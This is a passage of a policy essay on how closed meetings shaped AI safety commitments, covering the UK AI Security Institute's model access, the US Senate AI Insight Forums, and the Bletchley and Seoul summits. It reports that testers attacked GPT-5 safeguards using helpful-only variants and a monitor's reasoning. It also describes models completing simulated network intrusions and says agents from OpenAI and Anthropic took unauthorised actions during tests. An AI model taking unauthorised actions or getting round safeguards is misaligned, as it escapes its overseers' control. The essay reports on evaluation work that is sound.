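OpenAI's GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, both from 2025, are an exception because there is a public account of what changed. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the institute repeatedly attacked their safeguards using access that ordinary users never get. It could use "helpful-only" variants, which are trained to answer without refusing, and read the step-by-step reasoning of the program that monitors the model for misuse. The institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities, and OpenAI made fixes in response. This access went much deeper than the chat interface of 2023, but the June promise would not have entitled the institute to any of it.

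Google DeepMind was less forthcoming that year, releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without giving the institute access beforehand. TIME confirmed this months later, after the campaign group PauseAI UK had published a protest letter from lawmakers, according to *60 U.K. lawmakers accuse Google of breaking AI safety pledge*. A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that the company had shared the model with the institute. Both statements can be true if the company shared the model after releasing it, which could still count as "priority" access under the wording of June 2023.

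### Access in 2026

In April 2026 the institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing. It released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. By then the institute had £360 million in government funding, while its American counterpart was due to receive about $10 million for the year.

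Anthropic also gave the institute access to a later version, Mythos 5, but not to Mythos 5.1 before launching that model to a group of approved partners on 1 September. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time an Anthropic model had been kept from the institute before launch. That is more plausible than the Financial Times's broader claim, reported in TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, that no developer had previously done this with a major model. The case of Gemini 2.5 Pro contradicts the broader claim. Anthropic gave no public reason. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said nobody outside the United States had the model. He added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

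Later that month, the White House asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. Politico broke the story, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A senior US official said the administration wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Anthropic may therefore have been following Washington's wishes when it withheld Mythos 5.1, or it may have decided on its own.

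Access returned after 17 days, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He credited weeks of talks with the US government and the companies, including the king's gathering at Dumfries House, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. Narayan had lobbied for the change and had an interest in presenting it as a diplomatic success. If he is right, a closed meeting that produced no joint text helped restore access that had started with another closed meeting. He did not claim that the solution would last. "When you're reliant on someone else's technology", he said, you have to be "clear-eyed" about permanence, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access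 to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

The institute's findings of 1 December 2026 show how useful such access is. Its staff had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated network for an invented company with sensitive research, and expected it to remain difficult for some time. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, whereas the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed in every attempt. Nobody had planted a way in for the models to find. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra needed 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

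In the test, OpenAI's usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off, and the simulated company had no human defenders. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But the institute considers the result a minimum for what the models can do, according to RFJ's *OpenAI pulvérise un test de cybersécurité ultra difficile* (2026). OpenAI confirmed that the institute had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. Burnham had seen the findings before he warned publicly on 30 November that humans must keep control of AI. The findings became public about two weeks after OpenAI released the model.

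### How much the meeting achieved

The best argument for the Downing Street format is that Britain was the first country to reach such an agreement with the leading developers. The US government signed pre-release agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, fifteen months after the meeting. Sunak had a specific request and was meeting three people who could commit their companies on the spot. With sixty guests, a competitor or a lawyer might have asked what "access" meant, and the executives might have promised less.

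But a small private meeting did not by itself secure early access. Harris met four chief executives on 4 May, two of whom also attended the Downing Street meeting, and the readout mentions no offer of access to models. One possible reason for the difference is that Sunak already had a funded taskforce that could use the access. Another is that his government favoured light regulation, and early access was an easy way for the companies to show good faith and keep regulation light. Google DeepMind also has its headquarters in London.

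Critics point out that the promise left the companies to decide which models to share, when to share them and how far testers could look inside. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said after the Mythos 5.1 case that an institute which depends on volunteers "has no teeth". Even when the institute has access, its dependence on the companies gives it a reason to choose its public criticism carefully. Irving told TIME that the institute wanted to preserve its relationships with the companies and that this was hard to avoid "in a purely voluntary regime". The institute still reported in August 2026 that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unauthorised actions during its tests.

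"Goodwill" also only partly describes the companies' motives. They receive expert testing in return for access, and government institutes can draw on national security information that developers lack, as CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* notes. This helps explain why OpenAI went far beyond the vague wording of 2023. It also suggests that the arrangement is weakest when a company expects sharing a model to bring bad publicity or delay, or when its own government objects.

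Britain has considered replacing the promise with a law. Labour said in November 2023 that, if elected, it would require companies to submit new models for independent safety tests before release. It won the 2024 election, but in November 2026 the institute still had no power to compel anyone. Narayan said in his October speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026) that the government would "legislate wherever necessary". At the end of November, Burnham was still asking companies to be transparent and offering them the institute's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street.

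A legal duty would have dealt with a case like Gemini 2.5 Pro, where a company with headquarters in London shared its model late. The White House's request is a harder problem, because under a British testing law Anthropic and OpenAI could have avoided choosing between the two governments by postponing their British launches. The institute would then have had a right to test the models before British users got them, but it might still have had to wait for the US government.

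## The US Senate forums, autumn 2023: closed sessions with companies, unions and critics together

Between 13 September and 6 December 2023 the US Senate held nine closed sessions on AI, called the AI Insight Forums. Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, hosted them with fellow Democrat Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. The companies attended alongside union leaders and civil rights lawyers, whereas at the White House and in Downing Street they had met only officials.

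### Why Schumer closed the doors

Ordinary congressional hearings are usually public, and senators take turns questioning witnesses. Schumer thought this would not work for a subject as complex as AI. He wanted experts "talking to one another and answering questions" while senators and their staff "just listen", VentureBeat reported. Committees were also a poor fit, because each covers its own field and AI cuts across all of them. The four hosts, who called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, later wrote that they had moderated an "unvarnished discussion" between people who seldom met.

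The Senate continued to hold public hearings alongside the closed forums, however. In the week of the first forum, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley used one to explain their plan for an AI law, and the Commerce Committee examined consumer protection bills. The law firm Mintz (2023) noted that Schumer himself acknowledged that hearings were still important.

The rules were strictest at the first session, where the press was absent and senators in the audience could not ask questions. By 1 November, guests were answering questions from attendees, according to the Washington Examiner's *Schumer insight forums address workforce and high-risk industries*. The later sessions also produced more written material. Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies extreme risks from AI, recalls that the organisers asked guests for written statements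 of up to five pages in advance (Bourgon 2023, *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*). The working group's list of participants links to such statements for the last eight sessions but not for the first, which had the most famous guests.

### Who attended

| Date (2023) | Subject | Guests |
|---|---|---|
| 13 September | Opening session | 22 |
| 24 October | Innovation | 21 |
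| 1 November | Jobs | 15 |
| 1 November | High-impact uses, such as lending and health care | 16 |
| 8 November | Elections and democracy | 18 |
| 8 November | Privacy and liability | 16 |
| 29 November | Transparency and copyright | 19 |
| 6 December | Long-term risks and "doomsday scenarios" | 17 |
| 6 December | National security | 21 |

The figure of 22 for the opening session comes from *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (Miller, 2023), a running record of the series. The senators' own list has 31 names. The nine extra names are probably colleagues who accompanied a main guest, since nine organisations appear twice. Microsoft, for example, is listed with both its chief executive and its president.

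If each organisation counts once, twelve of the 22 were founders or current or former heads of technology companies, including Altman, Pichai, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Three led unions, two led civil rights groups and two led trade associations, for film studios and aerospace firms. The other three were researchers or ran non-profits. Julia Stoyanovich, a New York University professor who attended a later session, told Miller she was unhappy that the most visible forum had been so unbalanced.

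Fortune (2023) put the number of guests across the series at 165, which matches the table's total. Fewer than 165 different people attended, because at least four came twice, including Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, and Alex Karp of the software company Palantir.

The balance improved after September. Of the 108 guests at the first six sessions, Miller counted 44 from industry, nearly 40 from civil society and 14 from universities. Civil society includes think tanks as well as unions, and unions alone accounted for 13 of the 127 guests at the first seven sessions. The last session favoured industry again. Miller found only two civil society groups and one union among its 21 guests, most of whom came from technology, defence and security.

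### Elections and catastrophic risk

No guest attended both the session on elections and the one on catastrophic risk. Guests at the elections session included state officials from Michigan and Utah, civil rights lawyers, free-speech specialists and staff from Adobe, Google, Meta and Microsoft. OpenAI and Anthropic were absent from that session but attended the one on catastrophic risk, which Google, Meta and Microsoft did not attend. Other guests at the catastrophic risk session included two technology investors and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had both signed the open letter calling for a pause in AI development.

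Speakers on elections cited past incidents. Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, wrote about a 2017 campaign in which bots sent a federal regulator millions of comments from invented citizens. Damon Hewitt, a civil rights lawyer, described 85,000 automated calls in 2020 that tried to frighten mostly Black voters out of voting by post. The callers used cheap, primitive technology. Hewitt told Miller that with AI they could choose their targets more precisely and clone the voice of someone those voters trusted.

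The disagreement was mostly about remedies. Amy Cohen, who represents state election directors, wrote that a label on AI-made content must include something people can read without technical knowledge. Jennifer Huddleston of the libertarian Cato Institute thought existing laws covered much voter intimidation, and worried that a labelling law might apply to a campaign video just because software had written its captions.

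Microsoft announced election measures the day before the session, and Meta announced on the day itself that it would require advertisers to disclose AI-altered political ads. Both companies had someone at the session, which may have influenced the timing, but the approaching presidential election was reason enough to act. Senator Amy Klobuchar, who had introduced two bills on AI in political advertising, said afterwards that the country could not rely on voluntary steps.

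A month later, participants discussed catastrophic risk, where there was far less experience to draw on. In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, Schumer (2023) asked for a debate in "concrete and sober terms" and set aside one hour for risks and one for solutions. He then gave each guest thirty seconds to state a "p(doom)", a personal estimate of the probability of catastrophe. The question concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Bourgon's figure was in the double digits. Russell rejected the question because the outcome depends on what people decide to do.

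Russell also told Miller that the guests who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in AI. That is one participant's impression, and not every company with such an interest dismissed the danger in writing. In Anthropic's *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, Kaplan (2023) said that current systems were not an imminent concern but warned that AI might become hard to control as it approached the intelligence of its designers. Kaplan also explained Anthropic's safety framework, which implied pausing training if the company's safety measures fell behind its models, and suggested that such frameworks could be a prototype for regulation.

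*Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* (2023) listed four dangers that a new team would measure: tailored persuasion, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models acting autonomously. It contained no requests to Congress, but described the team's work as helping to keep OpenAI's White House commitments of July 2023.

The independent guests disagreed more sharply. Bourgon argued in a statement that people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable AI. Omaar countered in *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* that new technologies often prompt claims that humanity has acquired a power it cannot control, and urged policymakers to stay clear-eyed about such claims. Others wanted to deal with discrimination and disinformation first, partly because they thought this would also reduce the long-term danger.

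Schumer closed by naming points on which he thought everyone could agree. These included the need for enforced safeguards against short-term and long-term risks, and federal support for research on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend (Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*). In its later, more cautious summary, the working group wrote that guests "varied substantially" in their concern about catastrophe and mostly agreed on the need for more research and collaboration.

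### The roadmap of May 2024

On 15 May 2024 the four hosts published a 31-page roadmap for the Senate's committees. In it, they called for federal spending on non-military AI innovation to reach at least $32 billion a year as soon as possible. The figure came from an earlier national commission, but according to the working group, everyone at the October session had supported this level of spending.

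On present harms, the senators supported a comprehensive privacy law and asked committees to draft legislation against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. They also supported "consideration" of laws on intimate images shared without consent. For elections, they encouraged developers to improve watermarking and asked companies to protect voters from false AI-generated content before the November vote.

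The language on catastrophic risk is more tentative. The senators encouraged companies to test their systems in detail and not to release any that fall short of industry standards. They asked committees to consider rules based on what a system can do, and to work out when the law should require tests before release. They also asked committees to define AGI better, estimate how likely it is and how large its risks are, and then develop a policy. The committees were also to work out when an AI system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it as secret.

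The roadmap belongs on level 2 of the five-level scale. It contains many specific ideas, but no company signed it and no committee had to act on it. *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024) reported that Schumer had decided against one large bill and left committees to turn the ideas into law.

Congress has legislated on at least one of the roadmap's subjects. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them on request. This is a level 5 result, but the roadmap only briefly supported considering such a law, which is weak evidence that the forums caused it. On catastrophic risk, the White House was still relying on a voluntary accord in September 2026, which suggests that Congress had not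 created the system of rules the roadmap asked committees to consider.

### Candour against public questioning

Schumer left the first session "exhilarated" and said that senators had "learned so much", according to Axios (2023). Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator who attended, called closed sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent". When reporters asked if she had questioned Musk about his Starlink satellite service and the war in Ukraine, she said the rules barred questions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Schumer claims ‘some consensus’ on AI legislation*. Hawley stayed outside talking to reporters. The German Marshall Fund's *Taking Stock of the First AI Insight Forum* noted that other senators also objected to the secrecy and to having to stay silent, but it described the presence of guests from outside the industry as valuable.

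Some evidence supports the claim about candour. At the elections session, Yaël Eisenstat of the Anti-Defamation League, a group that fights antisemitism, raised reports that Adobe had sold AI-generated images of the Israel-Gaza conflict, with an Adobe representative in the room. At the session on high-impact uses, the head of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, praised its work in Ukraine, and a labour leader replied that the technology had also helped to identify protesters. Attendees told Miller that the looser format let guests speak more freely than at a hearing. It also let the head of Clearview take up a notable share of the time. Sixteen guests had two hours, or seven and a half minutes each if divided equally, and one who wanted to say more about discrimination in banking never got another turn.

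The public knows about these exchanges because participants described them to a journalist. Those participants evidently didn't regard the discussion as confidential, so the round-table format may have encouraged freer talk more than the closed doors did. Schumer could have tested this by running one session in the same format with cameras present.

Some senators learned from the forums. Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, had expected a "nothingburger" but found the first session extremely helpful. Attendance fell quickly, however. More than 65 senators came to that session, according to FedScoop's *Sen. Schumer’s first AI insight forum focuses on 2024 election, federal regulators*, but the two sessions on 1 November drew mostly staff because of votes in the Senate. Only two senators besides the four hosts attended any part of the session on catastrophic risk. Staff attendance was useful because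 staff help to write bills, but it is not evidence that the forums taught the Senate as a whole about extreme risks.

Warren's complaint about the chief executives holds up better. Altman, Zuckerberg, Pichai and Microsoft's Satya Nadella are listed only for the opening session, where senators could not question them. OpenAI and Anthropic later sent senior researchers, whose published statements are more detailed than anything on record from their companies' leaders in September. But a committee could still summon the executives to a public hearing. The Blumenthal and Hawley hearing, held the day before the first forum, left a full transcript, while what is known about the forum comes from official statements, guests' remarks and leaks.

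At the first forum, every guest raised a hand when Schumer asked whether government should regulate AI. Nobody there proposed voluntary commitments. The roadmap released eight months later was "light on calls for specific regulations", according to The Hill's *Schumer releases long-awaited AI roadmap* (2024). IBM's chief executive, who had attended the first forum, praised the roadmap, but most of the reactions collected in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) were negative. *The Road to Regulating AI* (Frazier, 2024) noted criticism of the roadmap's lack of detail and its focus on innovation.

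Progress was slow by Schumer's own timetable. In November 2023 he promised legislation in "months, not days, not years" and named elections as a top priority. When he previewed the roadmap in May 2024, six months before the election, he could say only that Klobuchar was almost ready to move ahead with election rules. The senators could answer that a discussion forum cannot pass a law and that they had meant the forums to prepare for the committees' work.

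## Bletchley Park, November 2023: a large summit with a small closed session

On 1 November 2023, while two of the Senate's forums were meeting in Washington, the British government opened an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, a country house north of London. Schumer had kept companies and critics together in every session, but Sunak did so only on the first day and then met a smaller group separately. Because his government published accounts of both days, readers can compare what the mixed group proposed with what governments and developers accepted a day later, which is not possible for the earlier cases.

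### The guests on each day

Matt Clifford, an investor who helped to plan the summit, expected about 100 guests, split roughly between ministers, company heads, and academics and civil society. He explained in UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023) that the venue was small and the organisers wanted a focused discussion. About 150 representatives attended over the two days, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

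The guest list in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) has 27 foreign governments, seven international bodies, 46 organisations from academia and civil society, and 40 from industry and related fields. Half of those 40 had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). The industry guests included all the leading American developers, the chip maker Nvidia and the Chinese companies Alibaba and Tencent. The list included no trade unions.

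On 1 November the guests split up for eight closed roundtables. Four covered risks: misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability, loss of control, and effects on society such as election disruption. The other four covered what developers, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should do. Three ministers, Britain's chief scientific adviser and four people from research institutes and non-profits chaired the roundtables. The chairs reported back in a livestream at the end of the day, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit Day one*. This gave the public more information than it got from the Downing Street meeting in May.

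Sunak held two sessions on 2 November. In the first, for governments and international bodies, he planned to discuss priorities for the next five years with the US, the EU, Italy, France, Germany, Australia and the UN, while Japan, South Korea and Singapore joined by video. He then brought in leaders of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, and some academics and civil society guests, to discuss model testing, according to The National's *Rishi Sunak to lead talks at first AI Safety Summit* (2023). Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan met her foreign counterparts in parallel.

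Most of the industry and civil society guests therefore seem to have been left out of the main meetings on the second day. Amba Kak, who runs the AI Now Institute, a research group that criticizes the power of large technology companies, attended both days. She told the leaders she was one of "woefully few civil society voices in the room", according to *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2* (Kak, 2023).

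### China's place at the summit

Sunak's decision to invite China was controversial in his own party. Former prime minister Liz Truss wrote to ask him to reconsider, according to Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023). Sunak argued that a serious strategy had to include all the leading AI powers. China sent Wu Zhaohui, its vice minister of science and technology. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences chaired the roundtable on unpredictable advances.

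Accounts of the second day differ. eNCA reported that China was not invited to the more sensitive discussions. According to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023), the Chinese ministry said that Wu had attended a ministerial meeting that day, although Britain had not listed him and he was missing from the group photograph. Both accounts can be true if Wu sat with Donelan's ministers while Sunak met the smaller group. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* supports this reading and describes China as invited only to the ministerial meeting.

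Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden had said on the first day that some sessions were for "like-minded countries" and that it might not be appropriate for China to join them. China is not a party to the testing statement that came out of Sunak's session, and its ministry would not explain why. China may have rejected the text, or Britain may never have offered it. Either way, the two-part design let Britain get China to agree to a general declaration and still discuss national security tests without a Chinese official present. But it also meant that the testing statement covered no Chinese developer, even though two had come to Bletchley.

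### Four outputs

| Output | Where it came from | Parties | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 1 November | Governments, before the roundtables began | 28 countries and the EU | 2 |
| Roundtable summaries, 1 November | The eight mixed roundtables | None | 1 |
| Support for a scientific report, 2 November | Governments, including the ministers' meeting | All countries represented | 3 |
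| Safety-testing statement, 2 November | Sunak's session with developers | Ten countries, the EU and ten company names | 2 |

Britain announced the Declaration as the summit opened, so the roundtables cannot have changed it. In July, the White House had also released a public text before holding a closed meeting. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the states recognise a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most advanced models and express particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also say developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety. However, no company was a party to the text, and the states only "encourage" developers to be open about their plans for dealing with dangerous capabilities. The text did not commit any state to changing what it was already doing.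 Its achievement was diplomatic, in that the United States and China accepted the same description of the danger.

The roundtable summaries include bolder proposals. At the table on loss of control, chaired by Singapore's minister Josephine Teo, participants thought that current models posed no existential risk but that nobody could rule it out for future ones. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), they considered greater restrictions on frontier development and "potentially even a pause" in some aspects of it. Participants at the scientists' table wanted the companies that sell AI to remain responsible for proving it safe. The summaries do not identify who made these proposals, and Britain stressed that it was publishing them as chair of the summit and not as its own policy.

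The scientific report was the most solid result. A week before the summit, Sunak had proposed an international panel inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research for governments. At Bletchley the countries agreed to support a "State of the Science" report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair the writing group, and the participating countries were to nominate experts to advise him. Outsiders can see whether this commitment is carried out, and it had a loose deadline because the findings were to inform later summits. It stays on level 3 because it had no outside check.

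An interim version appeared at the start of the Seoul summit in May 2024, and the series continues as the *International AI Safety Report*. The promise was relatively easy to keep because one government had taken charge of it, a named scientist had accepted the job, and reviewing existing research did not require any company to hand over a model or delay a launch.

### The safety-testing statement

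The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) names the governments of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, along with the European Union. It also names Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. These ten companies represent nine corporate groups, since Google and Google DeepMind are in the same group. The list omits eighteen countries that had joined the Declaration the day before, including India, Brazil, Kenya and China, and has no country from Africa, Latin America or the Middle East.

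The result was formally a statement by the chair, Britain, on what the session concluded. Its wording is much softer than Sunak's description of a "landmark agreement" to test models before their release. The participants "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models. Governments "plan, depending on their circumstances" to invest in testing, and will share results where this is safe and appropriate. The statement is on level 2 because it says developers have a responsibility to test their models, but does not oblige any of them to give a government access and sets them no deadline.

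Britain's summary of the summit goes further, reporting that the companies "agreed that they would support" independent evaluation and testing of the next iteration of their models, which would be level 3. The executives may well have said this at the meeting, but a company that later wanted to withhold a model from independent testing could point out that the testing statement does not include that sentence.

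It is also unclear how much the session added to the promise of "early or priority access" that Britain had obtained in June. Perrigo (2023), in *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*, reported from Bletchley that Sunak did not explain the difference or specify whether governments would get model weights or only query access. But Amazon, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI had joined the three companies from June, and governments had accepted a role in making sure outside tests happen. Britain did get access to models in the following years, but not consistently.

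Under the statement, governments see to the testing of models developed "within their countries" and, where possible, share the results with countries where the models will be used. Most of the companies on the list are American, so this gives the United States the leading role. The statement also preserves governments' responsibility to protect their own citizens wherever a model is used. When the White House moved to delay British access to new models in September 2026, both governments could have cited the 2023 statement in support of their positions.

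Some participants immediately questioned the reliance on voluntary commitments. Kak called the consensus fragile until legislators wrote it into law, and wanted enforceable consequences when a test finds a harm. Richard Marles, deputy prime minister of Australia, which was a party to the agreement, said that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability", according to the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*.

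### What participants raised and what they agreed

Britain's summary lists eight "more ambitious policies" that participants discussed and left for future sessions. The table pairs each policy with the closest measure that some or all participants adopted.

| Idea raised | Closest result |
|---|---|
| Put voluntary commitments on a legal footing | A plan to develop shared testing standards "in due course" |
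| Presume that a model is dangerous until its developer proves it safe | Risk assessment before and after release |
| Let governments test models during training | Tests before and after release only |
| Limit how often a model may fail or surprise its users | A plan to work towards shared testing methods |
| Test models where people use them, and require an infallible off-switch in critical infrastructure | Tests after release, but no off-switch |
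| Address the risks of open-source models, which anyone can download and alter | Nothing specific |
| Act against interference in elections | General concern about deceptive content and disinformation |
| Spread the benefits of AI and protect everyone from its harms | An £80 million programme for AI in Africa, funded by Britain, Canada, the US, the Gates Foundation and others |

Requiring proof of safety before deployment would have changed the most. Suppose testers cannot tell whether a new model would help a novice make a biological weapon. Under the testing statement, the company can study the result and release the model anyway, whereas under a presumption of danger it would have to wait until it could show that the model was safe. The participants suggested that such a rule might apply only above certain levels of capability, so that a model would have to pass through "gates" before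 release. Testing during training would also have let officials examine a model before it was finished, when it might have been easier to change.

The omission of elections is different, because the participants apparently did not doubt the danger. The subject came up at a roundtable on the first day and among ministers on the second. The ministers noted that many countries would vote in the coming year, that the risks were "already materialising" and that governments and industry needed to act rapidly, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summary for 2 November. Meta, Google and Microsoft were all at Bletchley, yet nobody obtained even a level 3 promise to label political deepfakes before the votes. Britain's summary refers instead to work on disinformation by the G7 group of rich democracies. The organisers chose to build the summit around the most advanced models,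 which may explain why they had no election text ready.

The list of eight is selective. It omits the possible pause that Teo's roundtable discussed, although Mustafa Suleyman of Inflection told reporters at the summit that the industry might have to consider one seriously within five years. The published summaries do not show who opposed the stronger ideas, so they cannot establish that the companies blocked them. Governments with very different laws may have been just as reluctant, and two days was little time to negotiate a rule that could stop a product launch. The comparison does show that the participants knew about the stronger ideas, so their absence from the agreed texts was not an oversight.

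### The summit as a deadline

On 27 October, six days before the testing session, Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI published their safety policies. The British government published its own guide to emerging safety practices the same day. The company policies were more useful to outsiders than most of what the companies agreed to at Bletchley, because anyone could read them and later check whether the companies followed them.

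Seven rival companies are unlikely to have finished such documents on the same day by coincidence. Their executives were about to meet ministers from around the world, and a company without a policy would have stood out. It is fairly clear that the summit influenced the timing, but its effect on the content is harder to judge. The same seven had made the White House commitments in July and had already promised to report on significant new models, so some of them might have published similar policies a few months later without the summit. The deadline also did not lead every company to publish a policy, since Mistral and xAI took part in the testing statement but were not among the seven.

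At the roundtable on developers, participants welcomed the policies but called them "just the baseline" and wanted improvements within months. They added that company policies could not replace standards and regulation by governments.

Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October, and Harris announced an American AI safety institute in a speech in London on 1 November. According to Perrigo, both announcements threatened to overshadow the British hosts. The order had separate origins in Washington, but the summit gave the administration a reason to have something to announce by then. Britain also launched its own AI Safety Institute that week.

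In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, Matthew Gill (2023) of the Institute for Government, a British think tank, praised the organisers. Because the government had arranged the summit quickly and important guests confirmed very late, he wrote, the announcements would have looked like "the upper end of plausible outcomes" two weeks earlier. He also called the aims narrow. His praise for the organising is fair, but he judged the summit against expectations rather than against the risks on its agenda.

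### The complaint about present harms and missing people

Two days before the summit, more than 100 civil society organisations sent Sunak an open letter calling the event a "missed opportunity". The campaign group Connected by Data, the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group coordinated the letter, according to Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023). The signatories objected that the summit was closed, that a few corporations were shaping the rules, and that it concentrated on remote existential risks while neglecting people and workers already affected by AI. They described civil society's involvement as "selective and limited", as quoted in the Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak*. The organisations associated with the letter included Mozilla and the AI Now Institute, which were both on the summit's guest list.

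According to Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?*, 11 organisations at the summit published their own letter after the Declaration came out, criticising its focus on future risks. Vidushi Marda, who works in Bangalore for the non-profit REAL ML, asked why most of the civil society guests were American or British. She told Perrigo that most of the important decisions were opaque "even though we are in the room".

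The organisers defended the small meeting by arguing that it could make progress where a large one could not. The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) promised chances to contribute beforehand and described the guests as people who had already given frontier AI some thought. The Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and the trade association techUK hosted discussions before the summit. On the choice of risks, Britain's summary records the view that work on frontier risks and work on existing harms were "not mutually exclusive".

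That is true in principle, but the results were lopsided. Only one of the four roundtables on risks dealt mainly with harm to society, and the states' agenda in the Declaration is explicitly about frontier risk. The letter's charge that large technology companies dominated the summit fits the second day better than the first, when academia and civil society had more organisations on the list than industry did. The complaint about workers is the hardest to answer, because the Senate had made room for union leaders that same autumn and a venue for 150 people could have accommodated a few.

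Kak did see one improvement, telling Perrigo that the organisers seemed to have widened the agenda late in the process to include nearer-term risks. The open letter of 30 October cannot have caused this, because the programme in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), dated 16 October, already included election disruption, bias, crime and inequality. Earlier criticism may have helped, or ministers may have wanted these subjects anyway.

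## Seoul, May 2024, and the summits after it: a company pledge with a deadline

Seven developers published safety policies in time for the Bletchley summit, though they had no written deadline. Six months later, two governments set one. On 21 May 2024, at the start of a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks within limits they would set themselves. These promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, were a harder test of the voluntary approach than the earlier ones, because they had a deadline and several companies later weakened the most demanding of them.

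### How sixteen companies came to sign

Britain and South Korea co-hosted the summit. Sunak and President Yoon Suk Yeol were to co-chair a virtual session for world leaders on the first day, and ministers were to meet on the second with selected guests from industry, academia and civil society, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. The hosts announced the commitments as the talks began, so the bargaining was already over, as it had been with the White House commitments and the Bletchley Declaration. It is unclear who wrote the first draft of the commitments.

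One paragraph of the Seoul text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, repeats the eight White House commitments of 2023 almost item by item, from red-teaming to the marking of AI-generated content. Nine of the 16 companies had already accepted the White House commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The seven that had not were Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, Elon Musk's xAI, Zhipu AI from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates.

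Zhipu's signature was a small diplomatic success. The testing statement at Bletchley had covered no Chinese developer. The leaders' declaration in Seoul came from the same ten countries and the European Union that had joined that statement, again without China (Australian Government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). The next day 27 countries and the EU agreed a ministers' statement, according to the law firm Freshfields, and China was not among them. Because companies signed the commitments for themselves, a Chinese developer could accept a text about catastrophic risk without its government joining anything.

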